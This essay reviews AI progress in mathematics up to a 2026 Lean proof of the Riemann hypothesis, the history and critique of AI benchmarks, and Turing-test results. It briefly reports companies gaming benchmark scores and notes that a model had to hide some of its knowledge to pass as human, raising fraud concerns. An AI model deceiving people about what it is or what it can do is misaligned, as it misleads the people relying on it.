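AI models solved minor open problems first. In January 2026 the software engineer Neel Somani pasted one into ChatGPT and had a full solution after 15 minutes, according to Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*. He checked it with a tool that turns proofs into a form a computer can verify. AI models began solving much better-known problems in May.

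| Date in 2026 | Result | Main check | Months after the 2025 gold medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Nine outside mathematicians | 10 |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Direct calculation | 12 |
| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | Lean | 14 |
| October | Full or partial solutions to 372 problems | Lean, for about 45% of the papers | 15 |
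| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Lean, with several independent checkers | 16 |
| 24 November | Exact exponent of matrix multiplication | Lean | 16 |

*Lean* is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step.

In 1946 Paul Erdős proposed the unit distance conjecture, a limit on how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model showed that some arrangements exceed this limit. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first "somewhat famous problem" that a language model resolved. The Decoder reported at the time that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

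The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another point. If a certain determinant, computed from the map's derivatives, has the same nonzero value everywhere, one can reverse the map near any point. The conjecture was that a single polynomial map then reverses it everywhere. The counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Fable, shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Checking it only requires computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, could not tell how much human interaction the solution had required.

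On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts covering seventeen branches of mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company's model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and made progress on roughly 9% of them. Tao complains that companies tend to announce successes and leave out failures, the number of attempts and the amount of human help, so the figure of 4,000 is unusually informative. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that in mid-November nobody had yet run the full set of Lean tests on many of the others.

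#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It states that every zero of the zeta function lies on a single line, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions. Mathematicians use the positions of the zeros to estimate how often prime numbers occur.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November. He had guided the model for months, so this was a different kind of achievement from October's single-prompt results. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language. He published no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

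The volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) describes four checks.

1. The statement is the right one. Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in number theory had vetted the wording.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
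3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it, including two that come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

These checks settle whether the theorem is true but don't explain why. They also apply only to the Lean code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof OpenAI released with its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. In that case, the Lean check is not evidence that the written argument works.

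#### Matrix multiplication

Four days after Alpöge's release, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that multiplying two very large $n \times n$ grids of numbers takes about $n^{2.25}$ arithmetic operations. Earlier methods had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2, as Andreas Maier wrote in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI had published a method that achieves 9/4 in October, and outside researchers had already re-proved it. The November paper added the proof that no method can do substantially better.

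### Was the Olympiad an early sign?

Results on minor open problems came about six months after the gold medals, on a well-known problem after about ten, and on the Riemann hypothesis after about sixteen. Each gap is a year longer if counted from the 2024 silver medal. The expert in the Reuters report predicted this correctly, which is the best argument for treating the medals as a true early sign. The skills also overlap, since a model that can work on a single problem for hours and write a readable proof has much of what research requires.

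But the medals and the research results could both have come from the same general improvement in language models. The gold-winning systems were general-purpose reasoning models, and such models were improving at many other things. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026) published forecasts about several kinds of task. By March, progress on long software tasks had already exceeded one of these forecasts, and in May and June two Claude models finished Pokémon games. Someone who followed only programming tests would also have had good reason to expect progress in mathematics.

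The improvement was uneven, though. When the blogger scored the forecasts in August, mathematics was well ahead of expectations, while making videos and organising events were only about on schedule. So the Olympiad result was probably some evidence about mathematics in particular. One likely reason is that proofs are easier to check than event plans, which makes it easier to train a model to produce good proofs.

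Olympiad results were a poor guide to the order in which models would solve problems. The best models of 2025 couldn't solve the sixth Olympiad problem, which several teenagers solved, but ten months later a model settled a question that professional mathematicians had been unable to answer for 80 years. No model had earned full marks at an Olympiad by then, though there had been no chance to test one on a new Olympiad.

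Both readings are partly right, and they differ mainly on what would have happened if AI systems had not entered the Olympiad. Companies would very likely have trained models to reason at length anyway, because customers pay for the same ability in programming. In that case, the research results would have come at about the same time. OpenAI's use of Olympiad problems to train for long proofs may have brought them forward a little, but nobody has measured by how much.

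Few people recognized how much the medals implied about AI's future progress in mathematics. For example, Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

The hypothesis had also become a milestone long before it was proved. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. After Alpöge's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, called it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams raises the alternative that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. The Planned Obsolescence forecasts offer some support for that, since in August 2026 an AI that could organise an ordinary wedding for 100 guests was still clearly out of reach. However,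 that was three months before the Riemann proof and involved a different model.

### The elliptic curve records

On 19 November 2026, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, gave an example of AI's limits involving elliptic curves, which are equations of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. A curve's *rank* is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are both fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and mathematicians compete to find curves of higher rank.

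Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31, and others have since found three of rank at least 32. One of the searchers, Samuel Li, estimates that he and others have searched about $10^{19}$ curves to find them.

All the new curves come from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Li has found several more surfaces that work. But nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and Blair Butler, one of the record-holders, thinks answering this would take a new idea. His collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected a new record every week after August, which would have suggested that somebody had a secret general method, but the records stopped at rank 32.

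This is good evidence that more searching alone can produce a run of records. It is much weaker evidence about what AI can do in general, since Alpöge released the Riemann proof the next day. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from another Quanta article, says that proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Nobody has yet been able to determine from its 17 million lines of code whether it also contains a new idea of the kind Butler means.

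### Refereeing and proof checkers

Journals depend on unpaid experts to read submissions, and AI has made papers much easier to write than to check. Tao expects a shift from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which proofs pile up faster than people can verify them, write them up clearly and work them into textbooks. Goldman (2026) concludes in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?* that journals are no longer needed, though he adds that mathematicians had complained about them for years before AI.

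In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the most hostile account, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution". In 1979 they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read a proof, criticise it and absorb it into their own work. A flood of unreadable proofs uses up the limited human attention that this process depends on.

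The Riemann proof, which came two days after the date of DeMillo and Lipton's paper, is a hard case for their view. The Lean community declared "full confidence" in a proof that nobody had understood. Social processes still mattered, because people had vetted Mathlib's statement and built the checkers, but nobody had to follow the argument. DeMillo and Lipton's argument about understanding is stronger, and Tao largely agrees with it. He proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result, even a computer-verified one, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

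AI also helps mathematicians check their work. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), published in Proofs and Prompts by Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, compares 656 papers posted online before August 2026 with 137 from August and September. A search for counterexamples to the papers' claims found none in 36% of the earlier papers and 61% of the later ones. The share with a major error fell from 6% to 1.5%, though the later figure represents only two papers. Many colleagues had told Gehrunger privately that they now run drafts through an AI model before posting them.

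The difference between the two groups of papers is too large to be chance, but it may exaggerate the improvement. If authors used the same kind of model as the search did, they will have removed exactly the errors that the search can find. The two groups may also come from different fields.

Readers now also use AI to check other people's proofs. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

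Proof checkers are the clearest case of changed practice, but their rise began before the medals. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts how the mathematician Peter Scholze asked users of the proof checker Lean to verify one of his proofs in 2021. Lean's developers set up a non-profit organisation for it in 2023. AI made Lean far more important, but Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) also describes a spike that year in bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects each proof, after AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one of the two that have themselves been proved correct.

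### Hiring, funding and training

The only evidence on hiring is testimony. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, asks committees to state in this year's job listings which activities they expect to stay valuable as AI improves. Tao thinks that hiring and promotion criteria, which rely on proofs being scarce, will work badly once proofs are plentiful. Neither gives evidence that committees have changed what they do.

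In 2021 the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre devoted to Lean. This is the clearest example of funding here, but it came too early for the medals to have caused it.

Mathematicians have at least begun to organise around training. In September 2026, 24 of them met at Harvard and drew up recommendations for doctoral programmes, according to CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026). Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, asks what departments should assess when a student can use AI to appear fluent, and insists that the student must take responsibility for the mathematics. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that talented students may conclude that the subject has no future for them, though no figures yet support this.

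In November 2026 Dartmouth College cancelled the following year's admissions to its mathematics doctorate, which usually takes seven to nine students. AI's role in the decision is unclear. The college's official reason was a review of the department, and D'Agostino (2026), in *It Is a Small Math Program*, notes that it was also trying to cut spending by $50 million. An anonymous professor in the department first named weaker federal support for theoretical research and the college's changed priorities, and then the challenge from AI, according to a Chinese news report, 封面新闻's *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026).

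Money is more likely to be the main cause. The same report cites a survey of 55 American research universities, which admitted 15% fewer doctoral students across all subjects in 2026 than in 2025. George Washington University had paused five doctoral programmes, including mathematics, to protect funding for existing students. It plans to offer fully funded places in mathematics again for autumn 2027.

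## Studies of how AI researchers turned scores into progress

Chess programmers had ratings, but most AI researchers before the late 1980s had no agreed way to show progress. Historians and sociologists have studied how scores on shared tests filled that gap. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, give the fullest account. They interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced formal tests to the field, and read the archive of the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford. They also tracked the popularity of different methods in 90,000 research papers from 1993 to 2018. The paper counts show when interest in a method grew, but not why. The interviews are good evidence of why people adopted the tests, although some interviewees were recalling events from more than thirty years earlier.

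### Funding without a measure

From the early 1960s, the military research agency DARPA gave a few universities millions of dollars a year for AI with hardly any conditions. By the 1980s, according to a history the agency commissioned, its managers lacked the expertise to judge the work they were paying for. The researchers had an understanding that they wouldn't embarrass one another in front of a manager, so managers watched for nervous speakers and restless audiences.

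Early AI researchers disagreed about which approach to take. Simon and Newell wanted programs that imitated human thought, McCarthy wanted formal logic, and Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell wanted networks modelled on the brain. They demonstrated their programs on small artificial problems, such as moving virtual blocks, but success on these seldom carried over to larger problems. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on computers and language, called the belief that it would carry over "the fallacy of the first step". Many later claims about milestones depend on the same belief.

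In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Pierce was highly regarded, and American funding for the field became scarce and stayed so until the mid-1980s. By the end of the 1980s expert systems had disappointed their buyers too, and funding for AI in general dried up.

### The common task method

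In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed awarding the money by contest. Charles Wayne, another manager there, ran the first one in 1987. The procedure became known as the *common task method*, or common task framework:

1. DARPA chooses a practical task, such as transcribing speech, and a score, such as the share of words that a program gets right.
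2. Every team develops its program on the same data.
3. A neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests the programs on data that no team has seen.
4. The best team wins the grant, and all the teams have to explain their methods.

The 1987 contest had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University's program followed rules, while a program from the company BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for finding the words most likely to have produced a recording. BBN's program won narrowly. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical method won easily.

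Linguists had dismissed that method as "dumb engineering". The score was crude, since it counted every wrong word equally, whether or not the mistake affected the meaning. But it settled a dispute that years of argument had not, partly because the contest only had to show which program transcribed more words correctly, and could leave open which school understood language better.

Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, use published papers and earlier histories to trace the custom of sharing test data through three episodes, which they chose because they found them striking. The earliest is from the 1960s, when two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and stored the 1,800 characters on punch cards. When they tried other people's methods on the cards, one method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy got 19.6%.

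That drop may exaggerate the method's weakness, because the cards held only 50 examples of each character to learn from. Still, the comparison required shared data. Woodrow Bledsoe, one of the method's inventors, then trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten. This was probably the first documented use of separate training and test data. Highleyman posted copies to anyone who paid the costs, but warned that his data made an "unintended, incomplete" standard. In the 1980s, DARPA's main addition to this kind of testing was to make funding depend on the score.

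### Why a single number caught on

A score let DARPA follow progress without having to trust the researchers' own accounts. In a conference abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (2011), the linguist Mark Liberman recalls that the method began as a safeguard against fraud, then turned out to be a very good way for researchers to exchange technical ideas. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that DARPA had the authority and the money to make the method the norm.

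Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, connects this history with the historian Theodore Porter's finding that US Army engineers adopted cost–benefit analysis only when political opponents challenged their judgement. On this view, people turn to numbers when outsiders distrust their judgement, and AI researchers faced that distrust after Pierce's attack.

Campolo calls the result "normalizing research". The phrase adapts the historian Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", the steady solving of puzzles by scientists who agree on the basics. AI researchers had incompatible ideas about intelligence, but a benchmark let them work as if they agreed. They could compete on the same test and make steady, small improvements instead of arguing about those ideas. Campolo presents this as a hypothesis and offers no new data for it. It fits the 1987 contest well, but he acknowledges that it can't explain why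 researchers accept one test and ignore another.

Researchers resented the tests at first, and one compared them to being back in first grade. But they were soon testing their own programs every hour, a routine that Liberman likened to gambling and called "addictive". Some laboratories joined the contests without DARPA money.

Campolo also argues that benchmarks direct researchers' attention to the present. Researchers compare each result with the current record and make a harder test when the old one becomes too easy, so they come to expect more improvement of the same kind. Under the common task method, a new record only has to beat the last one. The method did not supply the threshold a milestone needs, which has to be meaningful in itself.

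The field's growth may also explain why scores became important. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers and checked their recollections against publication data. The oldest remembered a small community where everybody knew each other and a demonstration was impressive if no machine had done the same thing before. The number of people publishing at the field's main conferences rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. Some interviewees thought scores took over because the field had grown too large to rely on personal trust. One pointed instead to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted new figures every year.

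Both explanations are probably right. Funders seem to have started the custom, and the field's growth later helped it spread. DARPA's contests began in 1987, when the field was still small, while the interviewees dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s.

### From the Netflix Prize to today's leaderboards

Companies later took over as organisers. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. It released 100 million ratings by 480,189 customers and withheld others for testing. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part, and a public leaderboard showed how close each team was to the target.

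In June 2009, a team led by researchers from AT&T reached the target Netflix had set. Netflix paid the million-dollar prize but never used the winning program. The program combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix's engineers judged that the extra accuracy didn't justify the work of running it. Netflix had also begun streaming films in 2007. It could now see what people watched and when they stopped, so predicting their star ratings mattered less.

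Leaderboards are now routine. By December 2023 Kaggle, a Google-owned website for contests ranked by leaderboard, had hosted more than 600 of them. When Google introduced its Gemini models that month, it reported results on over 50 benchmarks and claimed the best score on 30. It also said Gemini was the first model to beat the human score on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Google was using scores to advertise a product, whereas DARPA had wanted them to check on researchers.

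### Whether benchmarks narrowed the field

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks made AI research more productive but less varied. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers worked on many kinds of learning program, including decision trees, which people can follow, and support vector machines, which have mathematical guarantees. Journals also judged papers on more than accuracy. Papers often had a graph showing how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, which gave researchers a reason to design programs that learned from little data. Tables with the best score in bold have since largely replaced those graphs.

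After AlexNet's victory on ImageNet in 2012, papers on deep learning multiplied while the number on other methods stayed flat. Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture". Bigger neural networks trained on more data reliably scored higher, and journals and conferences favored record scores, so the safest career choice was to improve slightly on the current record-holder. A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that the shift to large networks and the emphasis on scores reinforced each other, because large networks are hard to interpret and reviewers had little else to judge.

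The publication counts are weaker evidence than the word "monoculture" suggests. Research on the older methods shrank only as a share of a fast-growing field. The curves would look the same if researchers had switched to deep learning because it worked better, without any pressure from benchmarks. Koch and Peterson themselves credit much of the switch to graphics chips and large datasets.

Some of the researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed had nearly the opposite complaint. They said that funders had neglected ideas that didn't score well immediately, including neural networks until 2011. Both complaints make sense if benchmarks favour whatever scores best at the time. Contests would then have held neural networks back for years before making them dominant.

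It is harder to say whether the narrowing did more harm than good. The drawbacks Koch and Peterson list are programs that nobody can explain, heavy use of electricity, and a shift of power over the field from government to big technology companies. But they also conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because researchers let outsiders set their goals. The 2026 results in mathematics also came from large neural networks, though nobody knows what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same money.

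### Narrow tests with general names

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues say they think AI researchers are wrong to treat a fixed set of examples as a test of vision or language in general. They compare this mistake to that of a museum in the children's book that inspired the paper's title. The museum claims to contain everything in the world, but the Muppet Grover finds that its door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

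Their evidence is a close reading of what people wrote about two benchmarks, ImageNet and GLUE. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) averages the scores on nine language tasks. In 2018 Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI cited results on both benchmarks, and in games, to support the claim that AGI might be possible in the short term.

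Sutskever's forecast looks better today than it did in 2020, when Raji and colleagues criticised it, because AI has advanced so fast since then. But they objected to the inference behind it, and a forecast can turn out well even if the evidence for it was poor. They accept that GLUE can test whether a program that learned one language task can use that knowledge in another. They object less to tests of machine translation, because these can resemble the work that somebody wants done.

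A benchmark can be informative without covering everything, just as a school exam can. But its makers need to show what it measures, and often they don't. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had either no definition of the ability they were meant to measure or a disputed one. Slightly under half had no argument or evidence that they measured it. The lack of evidence is the more serious failing, because disputed definitions are hard to avoid for abilities like reasoning.

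### How quickly benchmarks saturate

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results on 3,765 image and language benchmarks for *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. The results ran from 2008 to mid-2021 and came from Papers With Code, a website that recorded published scores. About half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates, which means many never caught on.

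Ott and colleagues had enough records to plot how the best score changed over time on 654 benchmarks. Some benchmarks had more than one scoring rule, so this gave 1,079 curves. They used a program to sort the curves by shape.

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little improvement | 378 | 35% |
| Little improvement, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

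A benchmark's curve can flatten because the test leaves no room for higher scores, because researchers have lost interest or because their methods have stopped improving. The sorting doesn't separate these causes, so the 35% is not a count of saturated benchmarks.

To compare improvements across different scoring rules, Ott and colleagues divided each one by the total improvement on that benchmark:

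$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

Here $R_i$ is the new record, $R_{i-1}$ the previous one, $A$ the first result and $M$ the best so far. If the record goes from 50% to 60% and then to 70%, each step has an $r$ of 0.5, even though the record is still 30 points below 100%. On this measure, gains on language tasks were modest until 2018, and large gains were somewhat clustered in 2018 and 2019.

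More than a fifth of the curves were nearly flat before they jumped, so slow progress on a benchmark is weak evidence that a milestone is far off. Ott and colleagues found no clear pattern in when the jumps came.

Their data are incomplete; they estimate that Papers With Code held about a third of all record-setting results. That estimate is based on 14 record-setting papers in a sample of 365, so from sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

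Attention was also very uneven. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined, and the top 5% of image datasets appeared in as many as the other 95%. Ott and colleagues found that seven of 20 popular datasets had their own leaderboard, compared with none of 20 unpopular ones. A leaderboard may attract researchers, or the makers of good datasets may be more likely to set one up.

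Researchers' recollections suggest that benchmarks now saturate faster than they used to. One told Gururaja and colleagues that people spent about 20 years improving scores at labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. Interviewees thought that programs now "solved" most new benchmarks within a few years or even months. When asked what they meant by "solved", most qualified this, saying that one can solve a dataset but rarely, if ever, a problem. Akhtar and colleagues more recently counted nearly half of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated. This also suggests that benchmarks saturate quickly, though the count doesn't measure how long they lasted.

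### The case for benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of these criticisms. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he reviews the charges of narrow goals, gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world, and answers, "All of this is true." But he argues that competition on benchmarks has been the main way machine learning advances, so anyone who believes in the progress must also believe that benchmarks have in some sense worked. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, but researchers put it on the internet and used it thousands of times, and the tests still identified better models.

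Progress alone is not enough to show that shared benchmarks helped, because other things were improving too. An article by Liberman and Wayne, as summarized by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, credits DARPA's successes in language technology to the common task method, but also to long-term funding, more data and faster computers.

Hardt's evidence about rankings is much stronger. Models that do better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, generally also do better on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but made of messy web images and otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. If those models had only learned ImageNet's quirks, the order should have changed.

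*Position* (2026), which argues that the field should value ideas over scores, cites studies in which the winning model often depended on which test the researchers chose, and chance differences between training runs could be larger than the reported gains. These results seem to conflict with the way landmark models keep their order on new tests. The likely explanation is that landmark models are far enough apart for their order to hold, while two entries separated by a fraction of a point are not. If so, benchmarks are good evidence of major advances but poor evidence of the small ones that most papers report.

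Benchmark results also changed researchers' opinions of some methods. The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning carried a stigma before 2012. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without striking results on a test that everyone understood. That may overstate the delay, because results on other vision and language tests also favored deep learning at the time. But the 1987 speech contest supports his general point, since it also led researchers to take seriously a method they had looked down on.

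None of this supports claims based on a human baseline, because those claims depend on a model's actual score rather than its rank.

Even the order is less reliable for language models. Hardt gives three reasons:

- Companies train models on much of the internet, so one model may have seen more material resembling the test than another. Training every model on the same practice material before the test can correct for this.
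- Many benchmarks combine scores from a variety of tasks into one ranking. Adding a weak model to the comparison can then change which of the strong ones comes first.
- People are running out of ways to check answers from models that know more than they do. Using a model as the judge helps little if it is no better than the model it judges. Even with the best statistical correction, it saves at most half of the human checking.

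One proposed remedy is to make benchmarks harder as models improve. Hardt's department proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds, according to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

### Whose interests the scores serve

DARPA adopted benchmarks to protect itself from exaggeration. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, feared that chasing records would itself lead to exaggerated claims of superhuman performance, unrealistic expectations and eventually another collapse in funding. The collapse has not come, but a good score can now bring a company far more than a research grant.

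Branford and Kraft argue that the best-known benchmarks mainly serve rich companies. They give two examples. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. Both organizations kept the arrangement secret until the launch, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft don't show that OpenAI broke the promise, but people who saw the score at the launch didn't know to ask whether it had.

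Their larger argument draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that many ordinary decisions can produce injustice without anyone intending it. Researchers compete on famous benchmarks because their careers depend on it, and large companies are best placed to turn the improvements into products. Researchers without enough computing power can't compete, and those who work on less common languages get little attention. The public has to take the scores on trust. Branford and Kraft describe these harms as forms of oppression, including exploitation and powerlessness.

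"Oppression" seems too strong a word for the situation of AI researchers, who are highly skilled and can usually find other work. It is a much better fit for the badly paid people who label the data. But the claim that benchmarks favour large companies doesn't depend on that word, and Hardt also finds it persuasive.

It is less clear whether companies also control what the tests contain. Of 40 datasets from 2018 that Ott and colleagues examined, 33 had a first or last author from a university or other public body and 11 had one from a company, with some having both. Academics therefore made most of the tests, at least in that year. Companies have more influence through the money they can spend on a high score and their freedom to choose which scores to announce. The milestones that became famous are therefore partly the ones companies wanted to publicize.

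## Declarations, contracts and rules that depend on a score

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in 1950, and the public knew about it long before companies chose which scores to publicise. People outside the laboratory have since used test results to declare a new era, divide up commercial rights and propose limits on AI development.

### The Turing test

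In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are the human. If the judge can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Turing intended the conversation to cover almost any field of human activity. He predicted that by about 2000 a machine would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the person after five minutes.

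Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's imitation game with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, who took turns as judges and as human witnesses. Each judge had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and an AI system side by side. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. In some games, Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 and Llama to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They analysed 1,023 games.

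| System | Persona | Judge took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

GPT-4.5 beat the real person nearly three times out of four when it was given the persona, and the result held in both groups of judges. Without the persona, it won 36% of its games. Whether that counts as a pass depends on the threshold, since 36% is well below the 50% that a judge would produce by guessing but above the 30% implied by Turing's forecast.

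Earlier results had the same ambiguity. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge talked to a single witness. GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of games in the first study and 54% in the second, so by 2024 it had reached the 50% expected from guessing. But it hadn't reached the rate for real people, who passed for human in 66% and 67% of games.

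The judges found the bottom two systems in the 2025 table, GPT-4o and ELIZA, about equally easy to spot, even though GPT-4o could write software and answer university exam questions while ELIZA mostly turned people's statements back into questions. A test that can't separate those two is a poor measure of intelligence, at least when ordinary people run it for five minutes. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly explained their verdicts by the witness's style and the flow of the conversation. Some correctly picked the person because that witness lacked knowledge any AI would have, so a model had to hide some of its knowledge to win.

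Very little followed from GPT-4.5's success on the Turing test. The result "barely made the news", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recalled the test "whooshing by" and found it a little strange how much daily life had kept going.

When Jones and Bergen published their Turing test result, ChatGPT had been public for more than two years, so hundreds of millions of people already knew that a machine could hold a conversation. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, and that such machines could replace workers. But most employers need a machine that does the work, whether or not it passes for human, and customers will often accept a chatbot they know to be a chatbot. Passing for human matters much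 more in fraud, which Jones and Bergen also warn about.

### Moving the goalposts

Another explanation for the muted response is that people had raised their standard for intelligence. In Scientific American, Deni Ellis Béchard reports a friend's argument that anyone from 1995 who met today's AI would call its intelligence humanlike, or even superhuman. He also cites Hofstadter's view that whenever machines acquire an ability once thought uniquely human, people downgrade it to a mechanical skill. Béchard sees the idea of AGI as a product of this habit. Once machines could win at chess and label photographs, people wanted a single system that could also solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning novels and make a fortune on the stock market, though hardly any human could do all of that.

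When a machine reaches a milestone, the result can show that the test never measured what people assumed. Among people, skill at chess tends to come with other abilities, such as planning and patience, so it was reasonable to guess that a machine would need those abilities too. Nobody could check that guess until a machine played well. Someone who then stops treating chess as a test of intelligence has learned from the result, as Shannon half expected in 1950.

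Some objections to a milestone are sound and others are invented to deny a system's success, and timing is the best way to tell them apart. Jones and Bergen trace the complaint that human judges are too easy to fool back to 1964, so nobody invented it to deny GPT-4.5's success. An objection that appears only after a system reaches the milestone deserves more suspicion. It can still be right, but its supporters should be able to name a task the system could do if the larger claim were true, and show that it fails. Jia and Liang did this for reading by adding one irrelevant sentence to SQuAD's paragraphs and showing that systems often failed as a result. People can say "that's only calculation" about any machine, whatever it does, without naming such a task.

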